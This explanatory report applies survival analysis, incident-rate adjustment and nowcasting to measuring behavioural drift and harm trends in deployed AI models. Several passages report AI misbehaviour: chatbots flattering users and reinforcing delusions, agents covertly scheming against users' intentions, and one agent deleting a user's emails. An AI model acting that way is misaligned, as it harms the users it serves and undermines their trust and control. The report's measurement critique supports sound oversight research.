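# Right-censoring and cohort artifacts in measuring behavioral drift of deployed AI models

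## Terms and basic methods for measuring behavior over time

Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI model behaves on comparable inputs. Developers look for it in telemetry, their records of how people use their systems and what those systems do. Outside researchers look for it by repeatedly asking a model the same questions. Both usually produce a curve, such as flagged conversations per week or incidents per quarter, and read it as improvement or decline. Demographers and medical statisticians have worked with similar curves since the nineteenth century. Much of their method deals with the fact that observers rarely see the whole history of the people they count, because some enter late, some leave early, and some have only just arrived.

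Reporting delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. It can make a constant rate of misuse look like a decline. For example, suppose 100 cases of misuse occur every month, and reviewers need up to three months to confirm a case. At the end of November, the developer's dashboard might show 100 confirmed cases for August, 90 for September, 70 for October and 30 for November. Misuse would seem to have fallen for three months running, even though neither the model nor its users had changed. By March, the November count would also reach 100.

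### Changed models, changed users, changed records

A measured change in behavior may come from the model, its users, or the records. Using fixed prompts rules out changes in the users. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 US presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. Midway through the month, Mistral moved the account to a new interface, though the user saw little more than a renamed menu option. From that day, the Mistral chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on them grew from about 31 characters to 90.

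*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change between two tests of a single OpenAI model name, accessed through the company's API. A second language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, negative behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion, outweighed positive ones, such as pushback and referral to help, by roughly ten to one. In October, on the same 14 opening prompts, positive behaviors outweighed negative ones by about as much. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran their tests is unlikely to explain the change.

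A model's answers also vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore begins with a null test, which takes two samples from one unchanged model and checks that the measured difference is zero within a stated margin. The closest earlier counterpart Kaplan found is in a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, where the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word "drift" for this run-to-run variation. Under this report's definition it is noise, and a curve must move by more than the noise to be evidence of a change.

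The design of a test can add a false signal. In Vasilyev's data, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5, and runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20. One more day of news is unlikely to change a verdict on a decision several years old. The more likely cause of the extra difference is the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day.

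Telemetry is harder to interpret than results from a fixed set of prompts because all three explanations remain possible. If thousands of students join in September and ask for help with essays, misuse per conversation falls with no change in the model or in anyone's habits. If the developer tightens the rule for flagging a conversation, the flag rate also falls. An analyst needs to know what the horizontal axis measures to tell such cases apart.

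### Four clocks

Most dashboards plot behavior by **calendar date**, which suits changes that affect every user at once, such as a server-side update or a new flagging rule. The choice of axis can alter the shape of the result. Plotted by date, Mistral's change is a single step on day 15. Vasilyev also plotted the average difference between two answers against the number of days between them, and in that plot the same step appears as a steady rise from 0.67 to about 1.0.

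**Time since model release** starts at zero when a version reaches users. It suits questions such as whether people find more ways around a model's safeguards as they get used to it. But it can be hard to know which version is running. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores at both effort settings Vasilyev tested, then returned to normal on release day. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change in that period. The cause is unknown, and it would not show up in a measure of time since release based on the product name.

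**Account age**, also called tenure, is the time since an account opened. Someone who opens an account to run one fraud campaign may misuse it in the first week or not at all, while a long-standing customer may drift into misuse slowly.

**Turn number** counts exchanges within one conversation, or steps within one task for an AI agent. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, tested in the ordinary chat window, referred users to outside help at similar overall rates. ChatGPT-4o made these referrals most often at turn 4 and less often afterward, while ChatGPT-5's rate started low and peaked near the end of the 20 turns, when the simulated user's messages were most extreme. Averaging over the whole conversation hides this difference in timing.

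The zero point matters whichever clock an analyst picks. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, say the time origin should be unambiguous and comparable between individuals, and note that one study may need several time axes at once.

Demographers use a Lexis diagram, named after Wilhelm Lexis (1837–1914), to show calendar time and age together. For accounts, the horizontal axis is calendar date and the vertical axis is account age. Each account is a line that starts on the horizontal axis at its opening date and rises at 45 degrees, since the account ages one month with each calendar month. The line stops when observation stops, and a dot marks an event. *Lexis* (Plummer and Carstensen, 2011) shows how to split the line wherever it crosses a boundary on either axis, so that each piece belongs to one period and one age band.

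Take an account that opens on 1 March 2026 and stays under observation until 1 September. The model version it uses dates from 1 January, and a new version replaces that one on 1 May. Cutting the line at each calendar quarter, at the release, and at the account's three-month mark gives five pieces:

| Piece | Length | Calendar quarter | Account age | Time since release of the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
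| March | 1 month | first | 0–1 months | 2–3 months (old version) |
| April | 1 month | second | 1–2 months | 3–4 months (old version) |
| May | 1 month | second | 2–3 months | 0–1 months (new version) |
| June | 1 month | second | 3–4 months | 1–2 months (new version) |
| July and August | 2 months | third | 4–6 months | 2–4 months (new version) |

The release clock resets to zero in May, while account age keeps increasing. When the chart includes many accounts, a vertical strip contains everything that happened in one period, and a horizontal band contains everything that happened at one account age. A diagonal band contains one cohort, the accounts opened in the same period. Cancer registries use the same grid. *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* describes people as contributing both events and time at risk to each cell they pass through.

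Turn number needs a separate chart. Plummer and Carstensen's method can follow any number of time scales, but they must all use the same units, and turn number is not measured in months. Turn number also restarts with each conversation.

### Events, exposure and the risk set

An event is what an analyst counts, such as the first confirmed misuse on an account. Its definition must not depend on anything that happens after the event's date. Andersen and colleagues give the example of researchers who require two diabetes diagnoses at least 30 days apart but date the disease to the first, when nobody could have known that a second would follow. Likewise, a developer who calls an account abusive after its second flag should date the event to the second flag.

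Follow-up is how long the analyst has observed a unit, such as an account, a conversation or a model version. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event, counted in account-months, conversations or, for a self-driving car, miles. The risk set at a given moment consists of the units under observation that could still have the event. If the event is an account's first confirmed misuse, the account leaves the risk set when that misuse occurs or when observation ends for any other reason.

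The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs within the risk set. When time comes in whole steps, it is a conditional probability:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

Here T is the time of the event, and the condition T ≥ t restricts the calculation to units that have reached t without the event. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses this definition and measures time in conversation turns. The event is the first round, out of at most eight, in which a model abandons a correct answer under adversarial questioning. Conversations that start with a wrong answer never enter the risk set, because the model has no correct answer to abandon.

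### Censoring and truncation

Observation of a unit often stops before the event occurs. The unit is then right-censored, meaning that it stays in the data but the analyst knows only a lower limit on its event time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows AI agents for up to 20 steps and records the step at which each one first makes a claim, which ends its run. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 is right-censored, and the researchers know only that its event time is greater than 20.

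Truncation leaves some units out of the data entirely. Left truncation omits units whose event happened before the records began. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* describes a fleet of power transformers that engineers have monitored since 1980, so the records omit any transformer that failed before then. Similarly, an abuse log that starts on 1 July has no row for an account that the developer banned in June. Right truncation omits events that come too late to be recorded. For example, an incident database with a cut-off date holds only the incidents reported by then.

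A censored account counts toward the denominator for as long as the analyst observed it, but truncated accounts are missing from every denominator, and the analyst can't tell from the remaining rows how many there are. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* observes that medical researchers often handle right-censoring correctly but overlook left truncation.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator, worked by hand

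The standard tool for right-censored data comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, who had in mind patients after an operation and vacuum tubes on a test bench. It estimates S(t), the share of units still free of the event after time t:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), multiplied over all event times tᵢ up to t

At each event time, nᵢ is the size of the risk set just before that time and dᵢ is the number of events. Each factor is the estimated chance of surviving past that time, given survival up to it.

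Suppose a developer watches six accounts from the day they open. Accounts A, B, D, E and F have their first confirmed misuse at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 months. Account C is clean when observation of it stops at 3 months, so C is censored. (Real misuse is far rarer than this; the high rate keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Account age | What happens | At risk (n) | Events (d) | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
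| 1 month | A misuses | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2 months | B misuses | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 3 months | C leaves | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 months | D misuses | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 5 months | E misuses | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.22 |
| 6 months | F misuses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curve does not move when C leaves, but the risk set shrinks from four accounts to three, so each later event lowers the curve more than it would have if C had stayed. In effect, the method divides C's one-sixth share of the sample equally among D, E and F, the accounts still under observation.

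Cruder calculations give different answers from the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.44. Deleting C leaves two clean accounts out of five after month 4, or 0.40. Counting C as permanently clean gives three out of six, or 0.50. The differences are small here because only one account is censored, but they can be very large. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, 100 items are tested for two years and another 1,000 for only one. Their method estimates two-year survival at 0.127. Dropping the 250 items that were still working at the end of their one-year test gives 0.018, which they call absurd.

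The right-hand end of the curve is not very reliable. The estimate of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.22 by the usual formula, which Kaplan and Meier also give, and the last two steps are based on two accounts and one account, respectively. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests ending the plot where fewer than five patients remain at risk. For these six accounts, the plot would end at month 2.

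### The person-time rate

A simpler measure divides events by exposure. The six accounts contributed 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 account-months and had five events, so the rate is 5/21, or about 0.24 per account-month. Epidemiologists call this a person-time rate, and Keiding (2014), in *Event History Analysis*, calls it the occurrence/exposure rate. C was observed for three months without an event, so it adds three months to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. Keiding's variance formula gives a standard error of √5/21, or about 0.11.

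A single rate describes the accounts well only if the hazard is constant, and in this example it is not. Up to the three-month mark, there were two events in 15 account-months, a rate of 0.13 per account-month. After it, there were three events in six account-months, a rate of 0.50. Splitting exposure into bands, as in the Lexis diagram, and computing a rate for each band shows this difference. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives the share of accounts still clean at a given age, while the rate gives the frequency of misuse per month of use and is easy to compare across periods, products or model versions.

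### The assumption about censoring

Both calculations assume that C left for reasons unrelated to its risk of misuse. Keiding states the general condition that units that leave observation should have neither a higher nor a lower risk of future events than those that stay. Statisticians call this independent censoring. When the condition fails, as when a developer closes an account on suspicion of misuse, they call the censoring informative. Among the six accounts, the true share still clean after month 4 is two in six, or 0.33, if C would have gone on to misuse within days of leaving, and 0.50 if it would have stayed clean.

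Ending data collection on a fixed date can bias estimates, even though the date doesn't depend on anyone's risk. Andersen and colleagues point out that when patients' prospects improve over the years of a study, the last to enter have both the lowest risk and the shortest follow-up. A developer who launches a safer model shortly before the closing date creates the same pattern among new accounts. Estimating a separate curve for each cohort removes this bias, provided that risk and follow-up are unrelated within each cohort.

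No test on the times alone can confirm the assumption. Kaplan and Meier noted that when an analyst has only the observed times and a label marking each as an event or a loss, a model in which events and losses are independent will always fit, and so will many models in which they are not. Choosing between these models requires further information, and Andersen and colleagues recommend recording why observation of each subject ended. For account C, the record would show whether the customer stopped paying, the study closed, or an investigator shut the account down.

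## Why incident counts are not rates of harm

A person-time rate needs a full list of events and a measure of exposure. People who follow AI harms through public records usually have neither. Their main sources are the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection drawn largely from news reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, which is also built from news. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three factors that such counts mix together. Written as a product, they are:

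expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being reported

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, one in 10,000 of them causes harm, and 2% of the harms reach a database. The database gains 20 incidents. There are several ways for that number to become 40:

| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 conversations | Share reported | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
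|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 10 million | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 1 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| Each conversation becomes riskier | 10 million | 2 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Use quadruples while risk halves | 40 million | 0.5 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |

In the last row the chatbot has become safer, and the chart of incidents looks the same as if it had become more dangerous.

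Comparing two periods is easier than measuring either one. If C is the count, E the exposure, h the harm per unit of exposure and p the probability of being reported, then

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If p is the same in both periods, it cancels, so an analyst who knows how much exposure grew can work out the change in h without knowing p. If p changed, dividing by exposure gives only the product of h and p.

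### Self-driving cars, where mandatory reports exist

Abraham and colleagues tested what a news-based count can show by studying self-driving cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports. It had none in 57% of those 128 months.

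The researchers compared the two records month by month from January 2019. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the database series to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, at two months, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. (The paper describes the shared period as 85 months ending in February 2025, but those dates span 74.)

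They also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

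Part of this disagreement comes from the sorting rule, which puts any month with no incidents into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". That phase contains 46 of the 85 database months, and none of them could match the DMV series because California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times, which is still poor, though more than the eight or so expected by chance. The database also includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, so the low correlation reflects differences in scope as well as gaps in news coverage.

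The clearest example of reporting and harm moving in opposite directions comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, which stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average standardized count in the AI Incident Database rose by 0.37 standard deviations, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in press coverage. The rise is not statistically significant, but an analyst with only the database would have seen no sign that Cruise had stopped operating.

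Dividing incident counts by miles driven should remove the effect of a growing fleet. California's mileage figures cover December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Raw counts were flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The paper concludes that growth in deployment, not growing risk, explains the counts.

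The evidence for that decline is weak, because its p-value is 0.274. If the true rate had been flat, a slope at least this steep in either direction would appear about 27% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.065 to +0.019 a month, which over four years ranges from a fall of about three incidents per million miles to a rise of about 0.9. The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles from California alone. A company that expanded into Texas would add incidents without adding miles, and the rate would seem to rise.

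Even the direction of the raw trend depends on the method. Over the full 128 months, a count regression shows incidents rising by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007), while a straight line fitted to the same series shows no clear trend (p = 0.775). Abraham and colleagues also report that counting incidents by the date of the news report gave a decline. The date matters for recent data too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists 109 incidents that editors added to the database between February and April 2026, and notes that some happened earlier.

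Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of relying on a model. They do this themselves with the California reports, leaving out Tesla because a human supervises its cars. From the reports alone, they identify Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. But they already knew this history, and no independent panel repeated the exercise. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so they can find changes in exposure but would miss a rise in risk per mile. They acknowledge that the transitions they found are changes in deployment.

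### Deepfakes, where the denominator is a guess

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. For their second case, 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, Abraham and colleagues needed an exposure proxy, a measurable quantity that should rise and fall with the real exposure. They chose GitHub stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to software projects. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. They then fitted this model:

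log(expected incidents) = a + b₁·time + b₂·time² + b₃·search interest + log(star index)

Search interest is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", a stand-in for press attention. The paper defines excess risk as the log of the actual count minus the log of the expected count. Excess risk shifts upward in March 2022 and averages 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. The paper calls this an irreversible move to an "endemic unmitigated" phase.

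The researchers repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months for the weight of stars. They found a move from low to high each time, but its date was less stable. With a 24-month half-life, the same as in the main analysis, the rerun put the break in September 2021 instead of March 2022. All three versions use the same eight projects, so they test the choice of half-life but not whether stars track deepfakes.

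GitHub stars may not track how many deepfakes people make. A star records one person's interest, and that person may go on to make no deepfakes or thousands. People who use a paid app or website may never visit GitHub. If better software let each user make ten times as many fakes, the star index would not change, and an analyst who divided incident counts by it would mistake the increase in fakes for an increase in harm per fake.

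The model's time and time-squared terms also make the sensitivity tests less reassuring, because they let it fit almost any smooth growth in incidents. If the star index grew too slowly, larger values of b₁ and b₂ would make up most of the difference, and the expected counts would barely change. This may be why the choice of half-life matters so little. This flexibility also means that a positive "excess" shows only that incidents ran above a fitted curve, not that harm per deepfake increased.

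The "unmitigated" label is also a judgment. The paper's own six-phase rule classifies the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers overrode it because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk. When they split the series more finely, the last eight months had the most incidents, at 13.2 a month, but an excess close to zero.

Recorded deepfake incidents rose from 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to more than six a month after early 2022. We cannot tell from these counts how much of the rise came from more deepfakes, more harm per deepfake, or more people watching for them. Abraham and colleagues partly concede this by describing their results as reporting dynamics relative to the availability of tools.

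### Asking a narrower question

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate harm and exposure separately, and to withhold an estimate when there is too little evidence. Three of them also worked on the self-driving and deepfake study. The method begins with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

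The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence for each. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings, ranks highest, followed by estimates built from proxies and then ranges supplied by experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two grades applies to the whole result.

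Two trends, in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure, determine the trajectory:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot determine one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues put deepfake scams in this category, and point out that attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

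Their main worked example is the number of conversations per year in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many instances of harm each covered. It found two entries covering two harms for 2024, and 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025, an increase in harms of at least 5,000-fold.

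Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries. Of the 12 entries, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and three are composite reports, which summarize many cases at once. One composite covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another covers an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to promote harms such as self-harm. The OpenAI statement is mostly about exposure rather than harm, since a user can show such signs and still get a good answer. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

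Composite reports, which cover many cases in one entry, can make a count too low if the analyst counts entries. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor for a study of nearly 700 cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is another, for more than 300. An analyst should therefore decide in advance whether to count entries or cases, and keep composites in a separate column.

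Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only as a lower limit and build their main estimate from other sources. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers take the 18% who are in the United States and scale up for other companies' chatbots by share of web traffic, which gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to the whole period gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, so exposure tripled.

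The harm estimate uses OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. These figures put the share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. In a simulation that allowed each harm estimate to be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, the weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

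Despite the long list of sources, the estimated improvement rests mainly on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired answers, so most of the data on user numbers cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. If companion apps did not improve in 2025, the estimated fall in harm per conversation is too large. The totals are less reliable than the trend, because OpenAI measured undesired answers in especially challenging conversations, which are probably worse than typical ones.

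### The count of scheming incidents

The most widely reported incident trend of 2026 comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. The researchers looked for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

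The search returned 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. The largest group contained 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's emails.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The researchers checked whether people were simply posting more, and found that posts passing the first filter grew 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. Incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61% of the posts that passed that filter, so growth in complaints explains only part of the increase.

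These adjustments use posts as the denominator, but the relevant exposure is the use of AI agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, and several more agentic models came out during the study period. An agent with access to a user's files can delete them, which an ordinary chatbot cannot do. If use of such agents grew fivefold and their behavior stayed the same, incidents would grow about fivefold, while complaints about AI in general might grow much less. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use of agents and changes in reporting among the possible causes, and say their method cannot reliably track a model's propensity to scheme.

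Press coverage left out that caution. Common Dreams, a news site, reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often" as in October, which turns a count into a rate. In an opinion column, Bordoloi objects that the study relies on its language where it should rely on its data. That criticism applies more to the headline trend than to the individual cases, many of which include screenshots of what the agent did.

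The total also depends on how strict the definition is. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A cut-off of 6 would leave only 182. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, applies its own criteria to cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44.

The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting month. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the monitoring, counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's 9.9 incidents a day are about the same as the 10.0 a day in the month to 12 March, though The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the change from June as a sharp rise. If the counting rules stayed the same, incidents roughly halved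 in the spring and then returned to their earlier level.

### When detection or reporting changes

For a count based on public posts, p is the chance that someone posts about an incident times the chance that the collector's software recognizes the post. Press coverage mostly affects the chance that someone posts. After a well-publicized case of an agent deleting files, users may post about similar losses they would previously have kept to themselves. In the deepfake model, an increase of one standard deviation in search interest was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p-value = 0.121).

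Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news brings them no closer to a rate of harm. The OECD notes on its incident monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits while the number of harms stayed the same.

**A new classifier** can suddenly raise the number of flagged conversations even if misuse hasn't changed. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations a month involve misuse. The old classifier catches 60% of the misuse and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations, which gives 60 true flags and about 100 false ones. The new classifier catches 90% but wrongly flags two in 10,000, which gives 90 true flags and about 200 false ones. Total flags rise from about 160 to 290, or 81%. Most of the additional flags are false because misuse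 is rare.

**A new reporting duty** can have a larger effect on the count. If companies voluntarily reported 5% of qualifying incidents and a law raised that share to 80%, the count would grow 16-fold with no change in harm. California's collision data don't have this problem because the reporting duty applied throughout the period that Abraham and colleagues compared.

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent and narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, while California's SB-53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, so a regulator's count could jump while public databases show little change. An analyst should record the date each duty begins,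 keep mandatory and voluntary reports separate, and fit separate trends before and after that date. If a new model comes out in the same month, the analyst cannot separate its effect from the law's using the counts alone.

Changes in detection are easier to correct if the developer has kept the original conversations and can re-score old and new data with one version of the classifier. Suppose the old version flagged 100 conversations in June and the new one flagged 180 in July. If the new version flags 170 of June's stored conversations, the like-for-like increase is 6%, not 80%. A random sample from each month is enough when a full run costs too much. A developer who cannot keep old conversations can run both versions side by side for a month and use the ratio between their counts to link the two series. The ratio will be misleading if the kind of misuse changes, because the new version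 may be better at catching some kinds than others.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored all five months of posts with the same model, which came out in February 2026, so a change of scoring model cannot explain their 4.9-fold increase. But a fixed classifier can still be more accurate for some months than others, for example if it classifies screenshots of newer agents more accurately. Human reviewers need to label a sample from every month to detect this. The study's check against human reviewers used only 52 posts, too few to compare October with March. The same issue arises wherever a language model classifies reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on reports from the AI Incident Database.

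Re-scoring cannot recover an incident that nobody posted about, but a developer's telemetry can include conversations that nobody complained about. If the logs are complete, exposure is known and p depends almost entirely on the classifier, so using the same classifier throughout removes most of the uncertainty about reporting.

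## Incidents that have happened but are not yet reported

The probability that an incident is in a database, p, also depends on how long ago the incident happened. Last month's incidents have had less time than last year's to reach the press and the database's editors. This right truncation makes the most recent counts on almost any incident chart too low. A steady series appears to fall, as in the earlier dashboard example, and a rising one can appear to level off.

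Plotting incidents by report date avoids the problem, since no report dated June can arrive in July. But in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out that counts by report date give a late picture of an epidemic and can distort it. Plotted this way, a crash from 2023 that first reaches the press in 2026 would count toward 2026. To see when behavior changed, an analyst needs counts by event date and an estimate of how many reports are still to come. Epidemiologists call this estimate a nowcast.

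### The reporting triangle

The usual starting point is a reporting triangle, which Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, used to follow an outbreak as it happened. Each row holds the events from one period, and each column holds the reports that came after a given delay. The oldest row is full and the newest has a single entry, so the known numbers form a triangle. Here is an invented one for AI incidents, with a cut-off at the end of June and no delay longer than three months:

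| Month of incident | Reported in the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 108 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 180 |
| April | 120 | 40 | 20 | ? | 180 |
| May | 135 | 45 | ? | ? | 180 |
| June | 180 | ? | ? | ? | 180 |

A chart of the last column would be flat, but the first column, which compares the months at the same delay, rises by two-thirds.

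The chain-ladder method, which comes from insurance, fills in the question marks. It first works out how much the running total for a month usually grows from one column to the next, using every month for which both totals are known:

- from the same month to 1 month later: (144 + 160 + 180) / (108 + 120 + 135) = 484/363 = 1.333
- from 1 to 2 months later: (162 + 180) / (144 + 160) = 342/304 = 1.125
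- from 2 to 3 months later: 180/162 = 1.111

Multiplying each incomplete month's count by its remaining factors gives estimated totals of 180 × 1.111 = 200 for April, 180 × 1.125 × 1.111 = 225 for May, and 180 × 1.333 × 1.125 × 1.111 = 300 for June.

### The same calculation in reverse time

These factors also give an estimate of the delay distribution. Let F(d) be the share of all eventually reported incidents that are reported within d months. The Kaplan-Meier method can't estimate F in the ordinary direction, because the risk set at each delay would include incidents not yet reported, and the analyst is still trying to estimate their number.

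Running time backward solves this. Of the 180 March incidents, 18 took three months to appear, so 90% took two months or less. March and April together have 342 incidents that appeared within two months. Of these, 38 took the full two months, which leaves 304/342, or 88.9%, that took one month or less. March, April and May have 484 incidents that appeared within one month, and 121 of them took the full month, leaving 75% that appeared at once. Each of these fractions is a Kaplan-Meier factor, 1 − d/n, with the clock reversed, and each is also one divided by a chain-ladder factor. Multiplying them gives

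F(2) = 0.9, F(1) = 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.8, F(0) = 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.75 = 0.6

The correction for any month t is then

N(t) = observed(t) / F(age of t)

For June this is 180/0.6 = 300, as before.

A simple tally of the recorded delays makes reporting look faster than it is, because recent incidents with long delays have not been reported yet. Of the 720 incidents in the triangle, 543 (75%) were reported in the month they happened, while the true figure is 60%. The tally also gives an average delay of 0.35 months instead of 0.70, and a corrected count for June of only 239.

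Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, describe a case from early 2020 where this error mattered. The average incubation period of COVID-19 was estimated at 3.49 days without correcting for truncation and 4.69 days with the correction. The correction raised the quarantine length needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. They also cite simulations in which the estimated average was up to 50% too low when an epidemic grew fast and delays were long, about the same error as in the triangle above.

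Some delays are right-censored instead of truncated. Suppose a developer opens a case whenever a user complains and closes it when an investigator reaches a verdict. Three cases took 5, 10 and 15 days, and a fourth is still open after 40. The standard Kaplan-Meier method can include the fourth case. Dropping the open case gives an average of 10 days, but the average for all four is more than 17.5. Charniga and colleagues note that excluding censored cases amounts to truncating the data, since only cases that finished in time remain.

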